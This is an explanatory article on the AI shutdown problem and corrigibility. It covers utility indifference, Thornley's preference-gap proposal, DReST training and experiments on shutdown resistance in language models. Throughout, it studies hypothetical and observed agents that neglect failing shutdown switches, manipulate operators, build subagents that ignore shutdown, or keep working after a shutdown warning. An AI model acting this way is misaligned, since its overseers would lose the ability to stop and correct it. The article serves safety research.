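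Other absolute rules carry a similar danger, according to the paper. A robot that must never kill could not drive a car, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. The paper treats shutdown as an easier case because the instruction is clear and people can provide what a safe stop requires, such as a pilot to take over from an autopilot. On that view, people are responsible for much of the mechanism's upkeep.

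*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) gives an agent five goals, in order of priority: deferring to the human, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. Nayebi combines the goals using finite weights, which can enforce this order because the task reward has a fixed upper limit. The specification also requires any new agent it creates to inherit the same five goals, so the agent needs no separate incentive to build obedient subagents.

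The second goal looks like what the failing switch requires, but its formula compares the agent's action with doing nothing:

$$-\,\big|\,P(\text{switch works if the agent does nothing}) - P(\text{switch works after its action})\,\big|$$

Cutting the wire of a working switch changes the probability that it will work from 1 to 0 and scores −1. But if the switch is about to fail, repairing it changes that probability from 0 to 1, which also scores −1, while letting it fail scores 0. Nayebi designed the goal to preserve access to the switch, not to maximize it, so the agent leaves a decaying switch to decay. The agent need not report the fault either, because the truthfulness goal penalizes false statements but not silence. If the goal instead compared each action with a working switch, repair would not be penalized, but the agent could then have a reason to keep improving a switch that is already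 good enough.

Nayebi also proves that if the agent has learned its goals imperfectly, the chance that it acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible grows in proportion to the errors. This result does not cover neglect of the shutdown mechanism, which can happen even if the agent has learned its goals perfectly. Nayebi says the design is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

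*Corrigibility Transformation* describes an agent that can refuse changes to its goals, including shutdown, without penalty. Its reward is what it would expect to receive if it refused them, plus a small bonus if it accepts. In a simple grid world, such an agent walks straight to its target and accepts any shutdown request on the way, instead of detouring to a button that disables these requests. The paper warns that the design does not discourage the agent from blocking updates when it loses no reward by doing so, so designers should attach at least a small penalty to disrupting the channel that carries them. If the switch is failing, however, the agent loses reward by maintaining the channel. The translating agent would get 99 plus the bonus for repairing the switch and 100 plus the bonus for neglecting it, so it would let the channel fail. The basic design does not cover subagents either,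 and the paper adds an extension for them.

### The four combinations

An agent can have attitudinal indifference, utility indifference, both or neither. The table covers translation agents that have no replacement. Their shutdown commands carry no information about pages, and their goals give no weight to human control. Agents without attitudinal indifference get a bonus of 50 if they are still running in the evening. Blocking the button always works and reduces output by 5 pages, while repairing the switch reduces it by 1. An agent that does not value its existence as an end in itself may still protect it in order to translate more pages.

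| Agent | Blocks the button? | Guards its existence for its own sake? | Repairs the switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither property | Yes | Yes | No, and would give up as many as 55 pages to break it |
| Attitudinal indifference only | Yes | No | No, and would give up as many as 30 pages to break it |
| Utility indifference only | No | Yes | No |
| Both properties | No | No | No |

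## Why might an agent with balanced utilities seek shutdown or manipulate people?

An agent with the correction term will not give up any progress toward its goal to make a shutdown command more or less likely, but it may give up a lot to influence the circumstances in which a command comes. It judges each action only by the cases in which no command follows. If it can arrange for a command to come whenever things go badly, only the good cases count when it evaluates that action.

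### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. Under the normal utility U_N, heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails is worth 0. The agent learns at the same moment how the coin landed and whether anything has pressed its button. It can watch the toss, or first build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

By Theorem 4, the agent values each action at the normal utility it expects if there is no press. If it only watches, the absence of a press carries no information about the coin, so watching is worth

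$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$$

If it builds the arm, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads, so the arm is worth

$$1 \times 10 + 0 \times 0 = 10$$

The agent therefore builds the arm, and would do so even if it lost 4 units by building it. The coin is still fair, and half the time the agent is shut down. In those cases the correction term brings its total up to 10, as if the coin had landed heads.

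The agent still gives up nothing just to change the probability that the button is pressed. It builds the arm so that the cases where the button isn't pressed no longer include tails.

The agent could also manipulate people instead of using an arm. Suppose the operators of the translating agent hand over the afternoon's scans at noon, just as they decide whether to stop it. Half the time the scans are good and the agent can reach 100 pages by evening, and half the time they are bad and it can reach only 60. The operators normally send a shutdown command with probability 0.5 regardless of the scans, so doing nothing is worth 80 to the agent. But it could spend part of the morning falsely convincing them that running the program on bad scans will damage the computer. It would translate 5 fewer pages, but the operators would then always stop it when the scans are bad. If no command comes, the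 scans must be good and the agent can reach 95 pages, so the deception is worth 95.

Soares and colleagues add that an agent without access to its shutdown button might commit to doing something destructive whenever it is unlucky, so that people shut it down. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem would allow this because it doesn't prohibit the agent from causing shutdown.

### Managing the news

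Soares and colleagues compare this behavior to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how well things are likely to go, given that one has taken it. The philosopher David Lewis criticized that theory in 1981 for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Someone following this policy might leave her umbrella at home because people without umbrellas are usually out on dry days, even though leaving it behind doesn't prevent rain. Similarly, building the arm doesn't make the coin land heads.

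The same reasoning can make bad gambles attractive. Suppose the agent can choose between a guaranteed 10 and a gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 1 on average. But if the agent also builds an arm that presses the button whenever the gamble fails, the button stays unpressed only if the agent wins, so it values the gamble at 1,000. It takes the gamble and almost certainly gets nothing and is shut down.

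The trick works in the model because the correction term f depends only on the agent's first action. That action comes before the coin toss, so f averages over every way the coin could land without a press. The trick fails in Armstrong's version, as the lottery-ticket plan did, because the compensation there depends on how the coin has already landed. The arm is therefore worth only 5, the same as watching.

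Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning, such as causal indifference, might also solve the problem. A causally indifferent agent calculates as if no command comes, without changing what it expects of the coin. Even after building the arm, it still expects tails half the time, so it gains nothing from the arm. But it still accepts bad bets about its own shutdown, as Taylor's example of paying a page for help showed. Soares and colleagues say Armstrong's version has the same weakness.

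### When good news brings shutdown

Conversely, the agent has an incentive to remove a mechanism that would shut it down after good news. Suppose somebody has installed an arm that presses the button if the coin lands heads. The button now stays up only on tails, so leaving the arm is worth 0 and removing it is worth 5.

| Arrangement | How the coin landed if there is no press | Value to the agent |
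|---|---|---|
| No arm | Heads or tails, equally likely | 5 |
| Arm presses on tails | Heads | **10** |
| Arm presses on heads | Tails | 0 |

People can play the same role as the arm, which makes the incentive to remove it less harmless than it may seem. Suppose the operators become suspicious and stop the translating agent whenever its output is unusually high. If the agent would reach 140 pages on half of all days and 60 on the rest, it expects 100 pages if the operators never stop it this way, but only 60 if they do. It would give up almost 40 pages to persuade them not to.

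Soares and colleagues consider this potentially disastrous because U_N may be faulty. An outcome that scores very well under a faulty U_N may be one that should make people press the button.

### Can an indifferent agent make sensible bets?

One might hope to find a better formula that keeps the indifference and removes the bad gambles. In *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (2023), a forum writer called Audere proved that no formula can do this in every situation. The proof concerns two conditions:

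1. **Sane pure bets.** If two actions carry the same probability of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected normal utility.
2. **Weak indifference.** If one action has a higher expected normal utility than another when shutdown comes, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers it, however the two actions affect the probability of shutdown.

The condition on bets is one way to formalize the requirement that the agent otherwise maximize U_N. Weak indifference captures the requirements that the agent neither prevent nor cause a button press, because an agent that violates it accepts a worse result whether or not the button is pressed, just to change the probability of a press.

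Audere's example replaces shutdown with a war between Northland and Southland. The agent is supposed to be indifferent to who wins, but it can profit by betting on the result. It sends its bet by courier to one of the two countries. The courier charges a small fee to carry a bet against the country he is visiting. He is also a persuasive pacifist who urges the king there to surrender, so whichever country he visits has only a 0.1 chance of winning.

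| Courier visits | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Suppose the agent plans to send the courier to Northland with a bet on Northland. Betting on Southland instead would raise the expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.8 without changing the odds of the war, so the condition on bets requires the agent to prefer that. Sending the Southland bet to Southland would save the fee, leaving the agent 0.1 better off whoever wins, so weak indifference requires it to prefer that. But the courier's visit would now make Southland likely to lose, so the agent must prefer to bet on Northland. Finally, it must prefer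 to send that bet to Northland to save the fee. An agent with these preferences could pay a little for each change and end up with its original plan.

A commenter on the proof explained how the story maps onto shutdown. Northland's victory stands for the agent continuing to run. Sending the courier to Northland stands for acting in a way that looks dangerous, so that people will probably shut the agent down. Betting on Northland is like starting resource-intensive, long-term work that is useful only if the agent keeps running, and betting on Southland is like doing cautious work that people can interrupt without much loss.

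Audere shows how to construct a similar problem for any utility function that gives at least two outcomes different values. The two conditions need not conflict in every situation, but no agent can always satisfy both without circular preferences.

The agent with the correction term satisfies weak indifference because it always prefers the action that is better if nobody presses the shutdown button. It must therefore make some foolish bets. In Audere's example, an agent that wants paperclips can bet on whether it will be shut down. The bet goes into a sealed container that nobody opens for 364 days, so it cannot affect whether anyone presses the button. The agent gains one paperclip if nobody presses it, but a million paperclips are destroyed if somebody does. The agent accepts the bet no matter how likely a press is.

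### Which condition should a designer give up?

Audere recommends looking for agents that break one or both conditions in clear, limited ways, so that any loss stays within known bounds. Refusing explicit wagers about shutdown would not be enough, because ordinary decisions can also be bets on it. When the translating agent waited for the better dictionary, it was in effect betting that it would still be running in the afternoon.

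The same commenter also objects to the condition on bets itself, imagining an AI that uses nanomedicine to make people more intelligent. It could run careful studies with people's cooperation, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence sooner but also rewrites people's values so that they never want to shut the AI down. If both plans carry the same low risk of a button press, the condition requires the AI to release the virus. The condition doesn't take into account that two actions can have the same probability of shutdown for very different reasons.

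A designer could instead give up weak indifference. Another commenter thinks agents should want to be shut down when their users want it, rather than be indifferent. But as someone pointed out in reply, an agent that also has a reason to keep running would then have a reason to influence whether its users want to shut it down. It could do this by being helpful or by misleading them about how helpful it is.

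Nayebi proved a related result about agents that maximize a single stream of reward in which later rewards count for less. Across a class of decision problems that includes an action for shutting down, no single reward function can meet all five requirements that Soares and colleagues set. This is why Nayebi's design uses several separate goals in order of priority.

### Obeying a person one has misled

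An agent may also manipulate people even if it has no interest in whether they press the button. *Human Control* describes an AI system that first chooses whether to manipulate its operator and later chooses whether to shut down. Stopping and continuing are equally likely to be better for the operator. If the system doesn't manipulate her, she asks it to stop exactly when stopping is better for her. If it does, there is a 50% chance that she fails to ask when she should. The system's normal reward is 1 if it keeps running, which we can take as a reward for its work, plus a bonus γ if it manipulates her.

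Under utility indifference, the system compares its options assuming that the person who can ask it to stop won't do so. Manipulating her is then worth 1 + γ and leaving her alone is worth 1, so it manipulates her even if γ is tiny. Afterwards it does whatever she asks. For example, a chatbot might flatter its users because flattery keeps them talking. The flattery may also cloud their judgment about when to stop, but the chatbot gains nothing from that side effect.

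*Human Control* gives the operator's expected utility as −1/4, compared with 0 if the system had shut down. The paper's formula for her utility does not produce this figure, but we can reproduce it by assuming that continuing is worth 1.5 to her when it is the better option and −4 when stopping is better. There are then three possible situations: continuing is better, stopping is better but she fails to ask for it, or stopping is better and she asks for it.

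$$0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.25 \times (-4) + 0.25 \times 0 = -0.25$$

With the same numbers, an obedient system that left her alone would be worth 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 to her.

Causal indifference fails in the same way. It also includes the case in which she asks the system to stop, but the system then stops whether or not it has manipulated her. If she doesn't ask, manipulation still gains the system γ, so the system manipulates her.

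### Why obedience is not enough for control

The missing property is vigilance, which *Human Control* had to assume in its proofs about both kinds of indifference. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever stopping would be better, given what she knows and how the agent will behave, and she may also ask when it isn't necessary. Someone who always asks for shutdown is vigilant but gets no use out of the agent. Better information about the agent's plans lets her stay vigilant with fewer requests.

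The main guarantee, as Carey (2024) summarizes it in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, is that an obedient and cautious system will not harm a vigilant overseer. A system is cautious if shutting it down would not leave the overseer below a neutral level of utility. A vigilant overseer asks the system to stop whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and an obedient system does so. She therefore does at least as well on average as if it had always stopped, and caution ensures that always stopping is no worse than neutral. If she isn't vigilant, the argument fails because an obedient system has no request to obey.

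*Human Control* defines control by what would happen if the human's values changed. An agent is non-obstructive if, after such a change, she would still do at least as well with it as she would if it shut down. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she tells it. It has worked out what she wants, so it stops exactly when it should. But if she came to care only about having her instructions followed, her expected utility would be −1 with the chatbot and 0 if it shut down, so she does not control it even though it serves her current interests.

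The paper proves that an agent is obedient and ensures the human's vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in her values and behavior that doesn't reduce her vigilance. To see why vigilance is necessary, suppose there is one situation in which she should ask for shutdown but doesn't. She could have had values that made continuing in that situation arbitrarily bad, and she still would not ask. The agent would carry on, and she would be worse off than if it had shut down.

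Even vigilance does not rule out all manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human might let it continue because the benefits outweighed the harm. The agent could also have manipulated the human into being vigilant.

*Human Control* suggests several ways to support vigilance, such as having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan or training the agent to explain its plan's consequences. But the theorem requires vigilance with certainty, and the paper predicts that some existing methods will fall short of that. Obedience is easier to test, because people can send a command and see whether the agent stops, but the system in the example with the manipulated operator would pass that test every time.

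### What changes without the correction term?

An agent that only places no value on its own existence has no reason to manage the news in this way, because it gives outcomes in which it is shut down their actual value. If the arm shuts the agent down on tails, the agent gets 0, as it would have without the arm. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching, and the agent won't build it if doing so uses up anything it values. It assigns a value of 1 to the gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, so it takes the sure 10.

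The translating agent without a correction term would also leave its operators' beliefs about bad scans alone. If it does nothing, it expects 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 pages. If it deceives them, it keeps running only when the scans are good and they don't stop it for some other reason. The probability of that is 0.25, so it expects 0.25 × 95 + 0.75 × 35 = 50 pages.

This agent makes sensible bets, but it violates weak indifference whenever it gives up pages to block the button. It may manipulate people for the same reason, for example by spending part of the morning persuading the operators that its work has no faults.

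The manipulated operator would be worse off with an agent that simply maximized its normal reward. That agent would manipulate her to get γ and then keep running regardless of what she asked. With the same numbers as before, her expected utility would be 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.25, compared with −0.25 under utility indifference.

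## Is having no preference about how long one runs a third kind of indifference?

Utility indifference works only if its correction term is exactly right. Thornley proposes an agent that also has no preference about when it shuts down, but still has none when the payoffs change. Thornley does not count this as indifference.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers A to B if it would always choose A over B, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. The definition does not specify what the agent feels, if anything.

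Someone choosing between two envelopes that each hold three dollars is indifferent. She has no preference, but one more dollar in either envelope would give her one. Now suppose she can't decide between working as an accountant for $60,000 a year and as a clown for $50,000. Another $500 for the clown probably wouldn't settle it, although she would certainly rather be a clown on $50,500 than on $50,000. She has a preferential gap between the two careers. If forced to choose, she may choose differently on different days, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out that an AI learning from her choices could mistake this for irrationality.

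An agent that lacks a preference between two options, X and Y, is indifferent between them if making either one better or worse always creates a preference. If even one such change does not, the agent has a gap. A single utility function cannot represent a gap. If Y⁺ is an improved version of Y and the agent still has no preference between Y⁺ and X, the function would need u(X) = u(Y), u(X) = u(Y⁺) and u(Y⁺) > u(Y), which is impossible. Preferences with gaps are therefore called "incomplete".

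Suppose the translating agent has no gaps in its preferences and is indifferent between stopping at noon with 40 pages and running until evening to finish 100. Since it prefers more pages to fewer, it must prefer an evening with 101 pages to the noon stop, and the noon stop to an evening with 99. It can be indifferent between a given noon stop and only one evening total, so the correction term has to change whenever the agent's prospects change. An agent with a gap could lack a preference between the noon stop and any of the three evenings.

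### Preferences only between histories of the same length

An agent's trajectory is everything it does and encounters up to its shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. This condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

A translating agent that satisfies POST prefers 40 pages by noon to 39, and 100 pages by evening to 99. It has no preference between any day that ends at noon and any day that ends in the evening, even if the longer day would yield 1,000 pages. This gap is larger than the one between the two careers, because the undecided person would presumably choose a career that offered a salary of ten million dollars.

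Thornley suggests measuring a history's length up to the moment the agent receives the shutdown signal. By this measure, a burst pipe that stops the agent at noon doesn't shorten the history, so the agent can still prefer to avoid accidents.

An agent with incomplete preferences might be exploitable. It might swap an evening stop with 100 pages for a noon stop, and then swap the noon stop for an evening stop with 95 pages. It has no preference between the two options at either step, yet it ends up with something worse than it had at the start. Thornley answers that an agent can make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past choices affect present ones in this way, but a designer only needs the agent to be able to do it.

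### From choosing at random to ignoring the odds

Thornley argues that an agent can choose at random between long and short histories without choosing at random between allowing and resisting shutdown. His reason is that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, there is some chance that it will be shut down early and some chance that it will be shut down late. Its choices are therefore between gambles that include all the same lengths, and it can have preferences between those.

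Thornley then adds an assumption about such gambles and illustrates it with an ice cream shop where a wheel decides the flavor. A customer with no preference among the flavors won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Likewise, an agent with no preference among lengths won't give anything up to make one length more likely. If one action is at least as good as another for every possible length, and better for some length, the agent chooses it. Thornley calls this property Neutrality.

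Suppose that blocking or provoking a noon command takes the translating agent as long as translating 5 pages in the morning.

| Choice | Chance of a noon stop | Pages if stopped at noon | Pages if it runs until evening | Expected pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | **40** | **100** | 70 |
| Block it | 0.1 | 35 | 95 | **89** |
| Provoke a press | 0.9 | 35 | 95 | 41 |

An agent that maximizes expected pages blocks the button, but a neutral agent leaves it alone because interfering would lose it 5 pages whether the day is short or long.

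Neutrality gives no answer when an action helps at one length and hurts at another. If the agent spends the morning building a glossary, it might finish 36 pages by noon instead of 40, but 108 by evening instead of 100. With further assumptions, including transitivity and ordinary expected utility among histories of the same length, Thornley proves a stronger result. The agent gives each action a the score

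$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell\, E[U \mid \text{length } \ell;\, a]$$

and picks the action with the highest score. An ordinary agent would weight each length ℓ by its probability given the action. Here the weight w_ℓ is the same for every action, so the agent gains nothing by changing the probabilities. It may know perfectly well that it can change them.

Designers set the weights through training. If they want noon stops to count half as much as evening ones, they train the agent to treat two extra pages on a short day as worth one extra page on a long day. When both weights are 0.5, the agent builds the glossary, because building it scores 72 and not building it scores 70. When a noon stop has a weight of 0.9, the agent doesn't build it, because the scores are then 43.2 and 46.

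This avoids an odd result of the correction term: the agent would wait for a better dictionary even when it was almost certain to be stopped first. The new agent would gain 10 by checking its terminology now, or 12 by waiting, if it is still running in the afternoon. It waits only if the weight on a noon stop is below one sixth. That is sensible as long as the weights resemble the real chances, but those chances may change after training.

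Ignoring the odds of shutdown can also make an agent reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that makes money for its user can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, but stealing will almost certainly get it shut down before it can earn another $100. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, yet the neutral agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley defends this by arguing that the agent then lets people shut it down and retrain it to care about theft.

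Neutral agents can manage the news too. Thornley imagines an agent that makes $2 if it shuts down early and either $2 or $5 if it shuts down late. Early shutdown is likely only when the $5 is on offer, so a late shutdown is worth $2.50 on average. If the agent first builds a robot that resists shutdown whenever the $5 is on offer, that average rises to about $3.33. Thornley expects the cost of such schemes to deter the agent, and a robot that costs $1 would. But an agent that gives early and late shutdown equal weight would still build the robot if it cost less than about 42 cents.

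### How this differs from the other two properties

With attitudinal indifference, the translating agent still prefers the full day because it yields 60 more pages. An agent that satisfies POST doesn't prefer the full day, either for the pages or for the sake of existing. Mao's equation subtracts one utility from another, so it can't compare a day that ends at noon with one that ends in the evening. The weights determine how much a page gained on a short day counts relative to a page gained on a long day, but they don't rank the days themselves.

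The agent can still value its own running when it compares histories of the same length. Suppose it gets the earlier bonus of 50 for running in the evening, and a burst pipe might stop it at noon. On days without a noon command, it again prefers guarding against the accident to not guarding, so if those days have enough weight, it guards itself for its own sake. POST therefore does not imply attitudinal indifference.

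It is not utility indifference either, because nothing makes the two cases equal in value. When a faster computer raised the utility-indifferent agent's expected utility, the correction term had to rise too, but an agent with a preferential gap needs no such adjustment.

### Training an agent to choose its length at random

An ordinary reward teaches an agent to pick whichever run length earns the most. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) tested a reward designed to prevent this, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then used DReST to train a language model and neural networks that collect coins in small grids.

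The agent faces the same situation 32 times in a row and cannot tell which lengths it chose before. On round i, a coin of value c earns it

$$\lambda^{\,n-\frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, n is how many times the agent has already chosen its present length in this series, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most coins the agent could collect at its present length. Dividing by m means a perfect short run earns as much as a perfect long one, even if the long run offers many more coins.

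The first factor discourages repetition. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.8, and the agent has chosen the long one eight times in a row. On round nine, n is 8 for the long run, so the exponent is 8 − 4 = 4 and the reward is multiplied by 0.41. For the short run, n is 0, so the exponent is −4 and the reward is multiplied by 2.44. An agent that could remember its choices would alternate. Since this one can't, its best policy is to choose each length with probability 0.5 and then collect as much as it can.

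In the grids, the agent moves up, down, left or right and collects coins by reaching their squares. It shuts down after a fixed number of steps unless it reaches a button that delays shutdown. Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality by the entropy of its choice of length L:

$$-\sum_{\ell} \Pr(L=\ell)\,\log_2 \Pr(L=\ell)$$

An even split between two lengths scores 1, an 80–20 split scores about 0.72, and always choosing the same length scores 0. Usefulness is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available within the length it has chosen. An agent that chooses a short run and collects every coin available in it is therefore fully useful by this measure.

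The table gives average results in grids that the agents had not seen in training. PPO and A2C are two standard training algorithms.

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the DReST agents were more useful, since the ordinary agents had done better in the training grids. They suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorizing those grids.

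The language model, Llama-3.2-3B, read descriptions of similar choices. After training with an ordinary reward, it took the longer run with the bigger coin in all 1,000 test cases. After DReST training, it took the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never chose an inferior option.

These results show that the reward produces random choices between lengths, but not whether it also produces an agent that won't give anything up to avoid shutdown. In 100 test cases, the model could get a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer, but this reduced oversight. The ordinary version did so 91% of the time and the DReST version 47%. That is a large drop, but a model that had only learned to choose at random would score about the same.

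A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, posted in June 2026, contains a better test. In one case, a model drafting a speech has a 60% chance of being shut down early, when its draft would score 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down late, when it would score 9. The model can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. Doing so raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but makes the draft worse whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent would never do it.

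DReST training cut the average probability of interfering from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. The training cases had involved only outcomes that were certain, so the models had not practiced this kind of choice. Both final averages were well below the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin. Interfering was each model's most likely answer in more than half of the cases before training and in fewer than 1% afterwards.

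A probability of 0.30 is still well above zero. The Llama model also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its work at both lengths. It seems to have partly learned to avoid anything that changes when it is shut down, which is a different rule from Neutrality. Qwen came closer to the intended pattern. It favored interfering when that improved its work and was nearly indifferent when it didn't affect the work.

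### What does the agent give up?

Thorstad objects that agents trained this way forgo benefits they could have had by running longer. In his example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins in the grid. A neutral agent presses it only about half the time. If the short run yields one coin and the long run two, the neutral agent averages 1.5 coins instead of 2. If the long run yielded 100, the agent would average 50.5 instead of 100 and still count as fully useful.

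He compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Whether or not you are jailed, you will wish you had kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a car owner refuses to pay $10 for protection because the money would be wasted whether or not the windshield ended up smashed. That reasoning fails because the owner would rather pay and have an intact windshield than keep the money and have a smashed one. Thornley points out that his agent has no such preference between a long history and a short one. The agent therefore isn't making the car owner's mistake, but the people who want the coins do have a preference between the two histories.

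Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. But they say an agent that did well by that measure would have to prefer longer runs, and such agents are liable to resist shutdown. They have not yet tested how much neutral agents achieve overall.

The loss depends on who controls the running time. If the operators decide when the translating agent stops, it works as well as it can within whatever time they allow. But suppose it could get permission to run until midnight, and finish 50 more pages, by writing a request that takes as long as translating half a page. A neutral agent wouldn't write the request, so the operators would have to notice for themselves that it was worth giving the agent more time.

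### Would it look after its switch and its subagents?

Thornley claims that neutrality has an advantage over the correction term. An agent with the correction term plans as if no shutdown command will ever come, so it has no reason to prepare for one, while a neutral agent gives some weight to an early shutdown. The claim holds for some preparations. Suppose careless handling after a noon stop would lose 5 of the translating agent's 40 pages on average, and a backup that takes as long as one page would prevent this. If the neutral agent gives equal weight to stopping at noon and continuing, making the backup scores 0.5 × 39 + 0.5 × 99 = 69 and skipping it scores 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 100 = 67.5, so it makes the backup. The agent with the correction term skips it because it compares only 99 with 100.

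A failing shutdown switch is different, because repairing it affects whether the agent stops. A day's length is measured only up to the shutdown command, so a day with a noon command counts as short even if a broken switch lets the agent carry on. If the agent counts every page finished by evening, it has a reason to break the switch, since on that short day it would finish 100 pages with a broken switch and only 40 with a working one. Designers can remove this reason by counting only pages finished before the command, as Thornley's numerical examples in effect do. The agent then gets 39 pages on a short day and 99 on a long one if it repairs the switch, and 40 and 100 if it doesn't. It therefore neglects the switch, as the agent with the correction term does under Theorem 6.

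The designers could add a reward worth 10 pages for actually stopping after a command. The agent would then make the repair, because repair would score 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 99 = 74 and neglect would score 70. The correction term would have cancelled this reward. But the reward doesn't help if the fault is in the wire that carries the signal, because repairing the wire only makes a signal more likely to arrive, and the agent won't give up any pages for that. Thornley notes that corrigibility also requires repairing safety measures, and limits the proposal to shutdown itself.

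Readers asked whether such an agent might build subagents that resist shutdown, and whether it would make sure that they didn't. Thornley conceded that POST alone doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid building such subagents, or that it will keep its subagents from resisting. If building subagents is a good enough move at every trajectory length, the agent will build them.

He offers two reassurances. First, the easiest subagent to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral, while a capable subagent that wasn't neutral would probably need its own training. Second, a neutral agent won't give anything up to avoid an early shutdown, so the prospect of shutdown gives it no reason to hide what it is building, and people can notice and stop it.

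The reassurance about copies does not cover the translating agent's two simpler programs, which are not neutral agents and keep translating after a shutdown command at noon. Connecting them to the command would take the agent as long as translating a hundredth of a page, so it saves time by leaving them unconnected, however long it runs. Another reader's objection implies an exception to the second reassurance too. If people would remove the programs but leave the agent running, the agent would get fewer pages translated in the same running time, so it would have a reason to hide the programs. Thornley thinks that people who caught an agent doing something they wanted to stop would probably just shut it down.

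## What can tests on language models show about their indifference to shutdown?

Because a language model has no written utility function, testers can't check directly whether it has either kind of indifference. They can only observe how it behaves when someone is about to shut it down, and what it writes about shutdown. A model that never gives anything up to avoid a shutdown command behaves as if its utilities were balanced, but so does a model that just follows instructions.

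For attitudinal indifference, Mao's definition does suggest what testers should look for, which is resistance that the model's task cannot explain.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known experiment comes from *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter and colleagues, 2026). As Thorstad recounts it, the researchers asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of math problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

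The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, ran a similar test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition.

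| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes first, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Shutdown request comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% can't be compared with the rates from Schlatter and colleagues, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in answers early. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time in the last three conditions.

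A model might resist in the original experiment because shutdown would leave its task unfinished, because it has misunderstood the situation, or because it values its own running. All three explanations predict resistance when shutdown interrupts the work, so a resistance rate of 90% does not help distinguish them. There was certainly some misunderstanding, since in a third of the runs where Gemini had no instruction about shutdown and failed to comply, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle.

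A model that strongly valued continuing to run should resist shutdown even after finishing its task, and none of these models did. But the tests could miss a weaker preference. Suppose the translating agent has finished its document and still gets a bonus of 15 for running in the evening, but dislikes defying an instruction as much as losing 20 pages. It shuts down when asked, so the test doesn't reveal the bonus. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that their results don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

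In the discussion below their post, a critic argued that instructions can stop a particular act of resistance without removing the reasoning behind it, since staying on helps with almost any task. One of the investigators replied that the source of the goal matters. If a model resists only to finish a task a user has just given it, the user can also give it a rule that outranks the task, whereas a goal the model carries between situations would be harder to override. The critic still saw much the same risk in a model that concludes anew in each session that staying on is useful.

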